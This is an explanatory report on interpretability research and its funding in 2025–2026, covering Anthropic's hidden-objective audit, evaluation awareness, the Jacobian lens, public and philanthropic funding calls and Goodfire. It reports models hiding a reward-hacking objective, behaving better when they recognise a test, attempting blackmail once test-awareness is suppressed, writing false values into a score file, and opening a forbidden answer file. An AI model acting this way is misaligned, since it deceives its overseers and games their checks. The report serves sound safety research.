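An auditor usually begins with a less specific question, such as whether anything is wrong with a model. In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could answer it. They used a model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned, for example, that reward models preferred recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes and hid the reason from users.

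The investigators did not know about this objective. The experiment compared teams that could examine the model's internals with teams that could study only its responses. Amodei reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several teams found the objective and that some had used interpretability tools productively.

However, his account does not separate the contribution of interpretability from that of the teams' other methods. Measuring that contribution would require comparing similar teams with the same access, some with interpretability tools and some without, across many models. Researchers had also planted the fault, and a planted fault may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training.

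### Amodei's case for investing more

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, about a month after the circuit-tracing papers. He described progress from car detectors in image models to SAEs and circuits, and said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure appears to include the dead latents in the largest dictionary, which had only about 12 million live latents. Amodei added that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so on either count Anthropic had found only a small fraction of them.

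He gave more weight to the recent work on circuits and the hidden-objective audit, which made him feel that researchers were close to a major breakthrough. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could find a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers could scan a model, train it to correct a fault and scan it again. He expected such checks to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and released its most capable models.

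Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this standard within five to ten years. But he thought AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding them. Anthropic therefore set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was much sooner than he expected the technology to mature, so the goal reflected the urgency he saw as well as the progress of the research.

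He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and encouraged academics, independent researchers and neuroscientists to join the field. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because nobody yet knew what such a law should specify. He suggested that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to make interpretability work.

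Amodei also had commercial reasons for investing in interpretability. He said Anthropic would try to sell it to industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and told competitors they should invest too if they did not want Anthropic to gain this advantage. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability companies, such as Goodfire. Anthropic wanted to spend more on interpretability, but the essay gives no budget or staffing target.

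### The case for investing less

The following month, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They wrote that companies and research institutes had put talent and millions of dollars into the field over 15 years, with almost no practical return. They wanted to give the field fewer resources and to plan AI safety on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability would not succeed.

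Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument was that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people need explanations short enough to understand. If a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, they argued, developers could probably build a much simpler model. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, and dangers often arise in those cases.

They also listed earlier disappointments. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. The components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, could look almost the same after researchers randomised layers of the model. Finally, SAEs had failed to beat a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

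The argument about complexity is a strong objection to explaining a whole network. Ryan Greenblatt's work at Redwood Research supports it, since he found no compact account of how small models choose between "is" and "was". The argument is weaker against narrower questions, because an auditor might learn that a model has recognised a test without understanding most of its other calculations. Rare cases still matter, since finding one problem does not rule out others.

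The record was also more mixed than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggested. Saliency maps do not try to reconstruct a network's internal steps, so their failure is weak evidence against methods that do. Their article did not discuss the hidden-objective audit or circuit tracing, which Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier. These results were some return on the investment, though they were not enough to show that Anthropic could meet its goal.

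Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to study models' internals, but they preferred representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns across many neurons without first explaining the individual parts. Hendrycks had helped develop this approach, so he was also arguing for his own line of research. If interpretability is defined broadly, the disagreement was largely about which kind deserved funding. AxBench gave their position some support, since directions found by simple averaging steered models better than SAE latents did, although prompting did better than both.

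### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic soon had a practical use for these methods. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and the developer may then trust the result too much. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested, but they can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

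Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025), Anthropic found that internal features for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when Claude read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Suppressing such features made Claude less likely to write that it was being tested, and in some cases made it behave worse.

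*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach, reports that subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness raised Claude's misalignment score from zero to 8 per cent. The original score was therefore more reassuring than it should have been. The intervention was ordinary steering, so the result does not depend on a large dictionary being complete.

Anthropic later withheld full results for a group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, covering blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's explanation in 2025. Claude had often written that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent Claude's behaviour in real situations. Evaluation awareness clearly changed this decision, but Anthropic cited what the model wrote, not a measurement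 of its activations.

Anthropic was still using SAEs in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents labelled, for example, "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but said the trend deserved close observation.

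### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding words that a model's current activations make it more likely to produce, now or later. The method needs no learned dictionary.

For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's final layer at the same position in the text and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 passages to get a table of numbers, *J*. To read a new list of activations *h*, they calculate:

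word scores = *U* × norm(*Jh*)

*U* is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into scores for possible words, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring words form a short list. Averaging over many passages is meant to find words the model is generally ready to use, not just words that come next in one text.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" while Claude was computing the answer, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the response. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which showed that the lens had found an intermediate step that affected the answer.

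Gurnee and colleagues compared these directions to the global workspace, which, in one theory of the brain, makes a small amount of information available for speech and reasoning. They took no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude could still write fluently when the researchers removed the most active of these directions, but it could hardly solve problems that required several steps.

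The researchers applied the lens to examples from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as Claude entered false values, and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor supplied invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude left them out of its answer without explanation. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests Claude took the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

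The researchers also returned to the model with the hidden objective. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a version trained without the objective, and an older method called the logit lens found neither word in the model with the objective. This task was easier than the one the original teams faced, because the researchers already knew which words would be significant.

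The blackmail scenario was a more direct test of evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the directions for words such as "fake", "simulation" and "testing":

| | Original model | Directions removed |
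|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Claude wrote that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. But the result suggests that recognising it sometimes helped.

Anthropic also published comments from outside experts in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the experts, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, thought the blackmail result was hard to interpret because removing the directions may simply stop Claude from writing words such as "test", and what it writes can affect what it does next. He still expected a real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where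 it did not mention a test. At the 7 per cent rate in the altered runs, those 52 would be expected to include about four attempts.

Nanda and two researchers he supervised reproduced the paper's core findings on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, although some of their results were weaker. He considered the J-lens about as useful as SAEs and suited to the same tasks. SAEs would probably capture more of the important concepts, but also more irrelevant ones, and the J-lens was limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. He was impressed that it had suggested an explanation he had not thought of for the missing search results. But he expected it to miss things and raise false alarms, so auditors would need other evidence to confirm what it suggested.

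He also thought the lens took much less computing power. It seemed to work with as few as ten passages of 128 tokens, though each required many calculations. OpenAI had trained its largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Anthropic's experience with SAEs may have helped its researchers develop and interpret the lens, but the lens does not need the SAE dictionaries that took so much computing power to train. Its success is therefore a better argument for employing interpretability researchers than for training larger SAEs.

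### What changed, and the 2027 goal

The clearest change has been in how Anthropic tests its models. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic now describes interpretability as an important part of its alignment assessments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) describes the roadmap as a public list of specific goals for the coming months and years. The findings on evaluation awareness also gave Anthropic a reason to treat good test results more cautiously.

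There is less evidence that a finding about a model's internals has changed a release. Gurnee and colleagues present the readings from Claude Opus 4.6 as case studies, not as the reason for a decision to release, delay or retrain it. Their work did lead to a new training experiment, in which they taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted during a task. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the directions associated with those reflections largely reversed the improvement. Nanda liked the technique but thought other theories of how models work could have suggested it.

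Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it has met or dropped its 2027 goal. The audits show that its methods can detect some problems, including a few that the model's answers did not reveal. To judge whether the methods reliably detect most problems, outsiders would need to know how many they miss and how often they raise false alarms. One way to measure both is to plant problems in a model, provided that the investigators do not know what to look for and Anthropic reports the failures as well as the successes.

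## Philanthropic and government funding calls, 2023–2026

Amodei encouraged academics and independent researchers to take up interpretability, but most of them need outside money to do so. Several foundations and governments offered funding between 2024 and 2026. Their funding calls are useful evidence because funders have to say what they want and usually explain why. A funder may cite a particular finding, argue that the problem is important whatever researchers have found so far, or point to equipment that academics lack.

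### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy published *A Call for AI Safety Research* in February 2025, more than three years after the 2021 call that Olah had written for. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, whereas the 2021 call had a maximum of $1 million. They could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organisation. Applicants had until 15 April to send a 300-word expression of interest.

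Open Philanthropy spent the money mainly because of the danger that AI systems would soon reach human level and pursue goals nobody had given them. Interpretability results mostly influenced which topics it chose. It listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar, but gave interpretability no separate budget. It acknowledged that these priorities partly reflected what its evaluators knew about.

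Seven of the areas fell under model transparency. In the table, white-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

| Topic | Priority | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Favourite | Progress on realistic tasks, compared with the best black-box methods |
| Activation monitoring | Ordinary | Tests of whether probes can catch harmful actions |
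| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | Alternatives to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or work on their basic faults |
| Toy models | Ordinary | Small networks that help explain large ones |
| Externalising reasoning | Ordinary | Small models that do more of their reasoning in writing |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Ordinary | Standard tasks for comparing methods |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | New models that are easier to understand by design |

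Only one of these seven areas was a favourite, compared with seven of the other 14. One of the favourites among the other 14, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling, also relies on a model's internals.

Open Philanthropy's detailed topic guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes SAEs and related methods as "a significant breakthrough" in identifying what a model represents. It cites the small-model studies of 2023 and the Anthropic and OpenAI scale-ups of 2024. But it also uses the two scale-ups as evidence of the method's limits, citing Anthropic's for doubts about how many latents have a single meaning and OpenAI's for reconstruction errors that did not seem to be going away. Because OpenAI's scaling curve had an error floor, it could justify either training a larger SAE or looking for a different method.

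Many researchers were already modifying sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Open Philanthropy preferred proposals that departed from them more substantially. Applicants who proposed work on finding features had to name the weakness they would address. Open Philanthropy also discouraged small changes that only raised scores on established measures.

Open Philanthropy was equally cautious about practical uses, writing that interpretability had rarely outperformed black-box methods. For example, it cited a study in which steering with SAE latents reduced bias no better than prompting. Applicants therefore had to compare their methods with the strongest black-box alternatives. In its guide, Open Philanthropy suggested looking for situations where prompting fails, such as when a model keeps hiding information despite explicit instructions. It expected existing techniques to fall short of many of its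 goals and was also interested in research on why they failed.

Its standard for probes was less strict. It knew of no one who had yet shown that probes were useful for realistic oversight, but it pointed out that a probe that performs worse than another detector can still be valuable if combining the two works better than using the other detector alone. Comparing the methods only against each other would miss this benefit.

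In 2021, the funder was particularly interested in scaling interpretability to larger models. By 2025, companies had done that with SAEs, and in its new call the funder questioned what the results were useful for. Much of the evidence for these doubts was in the papers that had made SAEs popular. The doubts were not a response to Google DeepMind's disappointing experiment on harmful prompts, which came out the month after the call.

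Some of Open Philanthropy's choices look less sound in hindsight. It recommended testing new methods on SAEBench where suitable, but Chanin later found two of the benchmark's metrics unreliable. It also set a high bar for work on more transparent architectures, which it thought had attracted more interest than their tractability deserved, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell good proposals in this area from bad ones. OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity made some progress in the area later that year, although one success on small models does not show that the area deserved a large share of the money.

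The funder has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It does not appear to have issued another broad call for technical AI safety research.

### A shared service for studying large models

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded access to models and left researchers to choose the methods. On 2 May 2024, Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) announced the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project to give scientists access to the inner workings of large language models. Users of commercial models usually see only the output, and few university laboratories have the hardware to run the largest open models.

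Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* justifies a $9 million grant by citing a growing gap between how well machine learning works and how well scientists can explain it. David Bau, who leads the project, told NSF that it would offer a transparent and cost-effective way to access the largest models.

This case for funding depends on a lack of infrastructure, not on any finding about features or circuits. If SAEs prove disappointing, researchers can use the same service to study probes, steering or methods not yet invented, so the investment is less exposed to the failure of one technique. It would still be a poor use of money if something other than access was holding researchers back. Redwood Research, for example, had good access to GPT-2 small but could not produce explanations that satisfied its own tests.

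NSF has committed the money in stages under a cooperative agreement. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in a database of government awards, records an increase in the commitment from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643, about two-thirds of the announced total. The computing power comes from Delta, an existing NSF-funded system at the University of Illinois. NDIF is working with a network of 63 universities and colleges to find and support users.

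A shared service can help outsiders repeat experiments on open models, but not on Claude unless Anthropic lets it host the model.

### The US and UK governments in July 2025

The US government also justified interpretability research on national security grounds. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, called for investment in breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, was to lead a new programme. The stated reason was that unpredictable AI systems are difficult to use in high-stakes national security work.

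The plan also proposed including these subjects in a forthcoming national strategy for AI research. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed both proposals but wanted them to cover more questions that industry neglects, such as how several AI systems interact.

The argument is based on what the government needs and would be just as strong if every existing interpretability method had failed, so it gives little guidance on which methods to fund. A White House plan also cannot appropriate funds, so the item is better evidence of political support than of increased investment.

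The UK government followed its announcement with funding a week later. On 30 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, opened the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers from any country could apply, and UK AISI planned to pay most grants monthly in arrears if grantees reported on agreed milestones. This lets the funder stop paying if a project makes no progress, but a small team needs enough cash to start work before the first payment.

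The UK government's general reasons for funding alignment research were the urgency of alignment and the prospect of wider AI adoption. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the government's claim that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption."

The Alignment Project's interpretability agenda relied more on particular results. It cited Anthropic's SAE studies of 2023 and 2024, and another study from 2025, as examples of expensive strategies that might substantially improve understanding of neural networks. This resembles Olah's 2021 reasoning, with results from large models in place of the curve detectors. But AISI wanted researchers to seek similar benefits at a fraction of the cost. The agenda also cited known faults in SAEs, including latents that should detect a concept but miss some examples of it.

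Several of AISI's questions were about whether a method would still work as models change. For example, describing latents by the words that activate them may no longer work if future models do much of their reasoning without writing words. A lie detector might also become less effective if developers train a model against it, even unintentionally. AISI also asked whether existing detectors pick up an intention to deceive or something related, such as whether a statement is true.

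In an introduction to its research agenda, The Alignment Project said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. A topic could therefore be on the list because too few people were working on it, even if its results so far were modest, so the agenda does not show that AISI considered interpretability the most promising approach.

### Schmidt Sciences' pilot

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, issued a call for interpretability proposals in 2026. It described the programme as a pilot that, if it found "signs of meaningful progress", might "unlock a significantly larger investment in this space."

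Announcing the condition in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards that whatever happened was a success. But Schmidt Sciences does not define meaningful progress in the call or say how much larger the next investment might be. Applicants and outsiders cannot tell whether a detector that beats the alternatives on a few artificial examples would qualify, or whether it would have to succeed in realistic use.

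The call was circulating by 25 March 2026, when UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) notified the university's science researchers. Proposals were due on 26 May. Each project could receive between $300,000 and $1 million over one to three years. Applicants could ask for computing power instead of money to buy it. The call gives no total budget.

Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect deception or steer models away from it. It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between a model's outputs or actions and what it internally represents as true or best. Interpretability suits this problem because a reader who sees only the answer may be unable to notice the contradiction. The definition also makes testing difficult, because researchers must reliably establish what the model represents before they can score a detector.

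The call cited specific findings as well as the importance of the problem. It described supervised probing as the best existing method for detecting deceptive behaviour. It also described work on steering models towards the truth as promising, but said that no detector worked for every kind of deception and no steering method made models completely truthful.

*AI Interpretability*, the web page for Schmidt Sciences' programme, also describes a competition between red teams and blue teams. The blue teams would try to detect deceptive reasoning or communication without knowing in advance which behaviours to look for. Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment used a similar approach. A competition among outside researchers could compare more methods and would not depend on a company's account of its own system.

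*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), from a separate and broader Schmidt Sciences programme, argues that researchers lack a scientific understanding of what makes AI systems trustworthy. The accompanying call offered up to $5 million per project, five times the maximum in the interpretability pilot.

### How the calls treated sparse autoencoders

Schmidt Sciences imposed the clearest restriction on sparse autoencoder (SAE) research. Its main call for grants excluded work on SAE training objectives unless the researchers also tested whether it improved monitoring or steering, so reducing reconstruction error was not enough. Methods also had to outperform baselines that do not use a model's weights. Schmidt Sciences said it was interested in negative results showing where ordinary fine-tuning does better.

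These rules resemble the lessons Google DeepMind drew from its own work, but Schmidt Sciences does not say that Google DeepMind's results led to them. Open Philanthropy had asked for similar comparisons before those results appeared. The Alignment Project's agenda, published four months after the results, does not mention the experiment on harmful prompts. It still treated SAEs as worth improving, with more attention to their cost and known faults.

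The funders had become more demanding about evidence, but not all of them had become less interested in SAEs. The change began before the best-known negative result, so they were more likely responding to several disappointments and a general lack of practical successes than to one experiment.

### What the money has produced

The Alignment Project has published the most information about its grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60 projects. New backers, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, had raised total funding to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

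The announcement does not say how much went to interpretability. AISI highlighted three projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning more easily.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and limits on an AI system's memory affect its behaviour.
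- Physicists and machine learning researchers at Stanford are developing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

LawZero's project is the closest to interpretability, but its goal is to make reasoning readable from the start. None of the three descriptions includes finding features or circuits in an existing model.

It is too early to expect much from these plans. UK AISI's timetable put funding decisions in November 2025, so the projects had been running for less than a year by October 2026. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications should reopen that summer. By August, it considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, so the delay is not evidence that the first projects had disappointed.

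Projects from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call could last up to two years, so some may continue into 2027. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in the summer of 2026 but does not appear to have published a list of awards. Its grantees have had little time to make the progress that might lead to a larger investment.

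## Goodfire and venture capital

Philanthropists and governments can pay for research that never earns anything, but venture capitalists need their shares to become worth much more than they paid. Goodfire therefore had to offer them a product as well as a science. Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Daniel Balsam founded the company in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. By February 2026, it had announced three rounds of funding, worth $207 million in total:

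| Round | Sum | Lead investor | Results Goodfire's announcement cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | None in particular |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Concepts extracted from a DNA model |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | Alzheimer's biomarkers, and half as many hallucinations in a language model |

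### The case at each round

Goodfire presented unintended model behaviour as a commercial problem in its seed announcement, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* (Business Wire), citing a McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders had experienced at least one negative consequence of it. The company promised tools that would let developers inspect and edit a model, with less need for expensive retraining or trial and error with prompts.

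The announcement cited no experiment, so investors were mainly backing the founders and the promise of the field. McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, while Ho and Balsam had built a recruitment software company. Nick Cammarata, who had sorted hundreds of images by hand for the curve detector study, recommended the team in the announcement and later joined it. Lee Sharkey, who had co-written Conjecture's first report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), also joined later.

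SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported the next round on 18 April 2025, the same month that Dario Amodei published his essay on the urgency of interpretability. Anthropic was one of the investors. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Here a decision-maker states a reason, but it concerns the whole field and mentions no result of Goodfire's. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report in The Information, put Anthropic's contribution at $1 million, or 2 per cent of the round. The endorsement was therefore probably worth more to Goodfire than the money.

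The round came a month after Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Goodfire's announcement still listed SAEs among its researchers' achievements. Ho also discussed using SAEs to resolve superposition in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, along with demonstrations of model editing and work on genomics.

By the third round, Goodfire had results of its own to show, and at least one investor repeated them. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of the venture capital firm DFJ Growth explained their investment by citing the Alzheimer's biomarkers and efficient model tuning in financial services. They also cited the researchers Goodfire had attracted, including McGrath, Sharkey and Cammarata. Venture capitalists often examine a company's claims in private before they invest, but readers can't tell from a public endorsement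 how thoroughly they did so.

### Concepts in a DNA model and biomarkers for Alzheimer's

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, processes DNA instead of text. Goodfire published its interpretation of the model in February 2025, two months before the Series A. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, said in the funding announcement that Goodfire's tools had allowed the institute to extract "novel biological concepts".

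Researchers can interpret a latent in a language model by reading the passages that activate it, but they can't read DNA in the same way. For a genomic model, they can instead compare where a latent is active with the genes and other structures that biologists have already marked on a genome. A close match is good evidence that the latent tracks something real, but it also means the concept is already known. To show that an unfamiliar latent represents unknown biology, researchers would need further evidence, such as a laboratory experiment.

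The funding announcement contains no measurement of either kind and no comparison with a baseline. A DNA model with random weights would be a useful baseline, since Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random language models could score about as well as those trained on real ones. DNA also contains many repeated patterns, which random weights might preserve. Hsu is well placed to judge whether the work helped his institute, but he was one of Goodfire's earliest collaborators, so his praise is not independent confirmation. Goodfire was more cautious about its work with the Mayo Clinic on medical models, writing that the two teams were "attempting" to reveal concepts that might include new biomarkers.

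Goodfire made a bolder claim about Alzheimer's in its Series B announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The company said it had identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, for detecting Alzheimer's by studying the internals of Prima Mente's model of epigenetic data. Such data records chemical changes to DNA that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. Goodfire called the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained for general use.

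The property of a sample that the model uses to distinguish patients from healthy people might be a sign of Alzheimer's, but it might also reflect old age or how the clinics collected or stored the samples. Researchers would normally test it on people from a different clinic, and compare its accuracy with that of existing blood tests and of a simple statistical model using the same data. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients, the accuracy or any such comparison, and it names no outside group that has confirmed the finding. The notes to a podcast about the company, Latent.Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), use the safer description "early biomarker discovery work".

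Goodfire also cited an older study as the first proof that people can learn from a model's internals. McGrath and others had extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to a grandmaster. The study supports the general idea, but McGrath did the work at DeepMind, and a chess engine can check a move much faster than doctors can check a biomarker.

### Selling probes instead of latents

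Goodfire's main product at the time of the Series A was Ember, a platform that the company promised would give direct access to a model's "internal thoughts". Customers could use it to steer a model's behaviour. Myra Deng, the company's head of product, told Latent.Space in February 2026 that the first version had worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning, so the team had started over. AxBench also found that prompting steered models far better than SAE latents did.

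Goodfire also started with SAEs for detection, training classifiers on their latents to find hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. Deng said that probes on the raw activations had performed better in many cases, which surprised her because an SAE is supposed to separate concepts cleanly. Her colleague Mark Bissell concluded that a customer who already knows which behaviour to remove is often better off with a probe. Both work for a company that had promoted SAEs to investors, so the admission is more persuasive than the same remark from a rival would be. It also matches the findings of Google DeepMind and of Kantamneni and colleagues.

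Deng described one exception, at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer that uses Goodfire's tools to find personal information in users' messages before passing them to other companies' models. Goodfire could not train a classifier on real customers' data, so it used invented examples and hoped the result would work on real messages in both Japanese and English. It also had to identify the exact tokens to delete, not just the messages containing them. An SAE-based method worked well, and Deng thought this was because the training data was noisy.

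Her explanation is plausible but uncertain, because SAE-based classifiers had shown no such advantage when Kantamneni and colleagues tested them with wrong labels or when Smith and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar data. Rakuten's decision to use the system every day is evidence of practical value that a benchmark cannot provide, but it does not show why the SAE helped or whether it would help other customers.

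The commercial argument for probes is largely that they save money and time. Companies often screen messages with a second language model, which they have to host and which delays every response. A probe reuses the first model's activations, so it adds almost no delay. This is a good reason to buy Goodfire's product, but a weak argument for the large dictionaries that companies trained in 2024. Probes are an old and widely available technique, so Goodfire's advantage over a customer's own engineers would have to come from better training data, better software or experience of what goes wrong.

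Goodfire has continued to use SAEs. Bissell demonstrated one on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 by amplifying a latent for Gen Z slang. Within seconds, the model's reasoning and answers were full of slang, although it could still use its tools. This showed that Goodfire could steer a very large model while it was running, but not that customers need this capability. A prompt asking for slang would presumably work too, and one of the podcast's hosts said the practical use was still to be determined. A later product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments for customers. AI Engineer lists probes and SAEs among Silico's tools.

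### Rewarding a model for its internal signals

The most ambitious use of probes is to change what a model learns. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published around the time of the Series B, McGrath explained how the company had used a probe to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

The obvious way to reduce hallucinations is to train the model directly against a probe that detects them. Researchers have long worried that the model would then change its activations to avoid detection while still inventing facts, and McGrath agreed that simple versions of the method fail this way. Goodfire therefore ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the readings to set the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earned a high reward. Because training does not change the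 copy's weights, the model cannot avoid detection just by representing its own hallucinations differently. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognise.

McGrath reported that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. More surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the newly trained model, not just in the frozen copy. If other researchers can repeat this, the result would be useful because it would mean developers can sometimes train a model on an internal signal without destroying the signal.

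Goodfire told investors that it had cut hallucinations "by half", but it didn't explain in the announcement how it counted them. A model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong could halve its mistakes by refusing half the questions at random, but its correct answers would also fall from 800 to 400. A fair test would count correct answers as well as false ones. It would also compare Goodfire's method with ordinary training of similar cost, such as a reward from a second language model that checks the facts. Goodfire reported neither result in the announcement and mentioned no outside replication.

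McGrath wanted eventually to choose what a model learns from each example. He illustrated this with a text in which a model solves simple maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach it both maths and pirate speech. To separate the two, Goodfire calculated a score for each SAE latent:

score = average of *f*(*t*) × (*d* · *g*(*t*))

Here *f*(*t*) is the latent's activation at position *t* in the text, *d* is its direction, and *g*(*t*) is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how small changes to the activations would affect the training loss. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A latent gets a large score if it is active where training pushes strongly along its direction. The highest-scoring latents included some for pirate speech, but also some for encouraging language and sentences beginning with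 "So", which had little to do with maths.

Preventing a model from learning something can be hard even when researchers know it is about to happen. McGrath wrote that removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same habit another way. He said that other algorithms do work but did not describe them. He also acknowledged that current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours. He argued that this research gives interpretability a measurable goal, because researchers can check whether training produced the model they wanted. He agreed with Google DeepMind's pragmatic team on that point, although he chose a different task.

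Goodfire announced a related experiment on 5 November 2026. Booth reported in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, an article for *TIME*, that researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, which they told the models not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that penalising them when a probe detected cheating sharply reduced this. The comparison with ordinary training is clearer than anything in the Series B announcement, and it is easy to check whether a model opened the file. But the models were about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, a co-author, expected the signals to be clearer in larger models, but the experiment could not test this.

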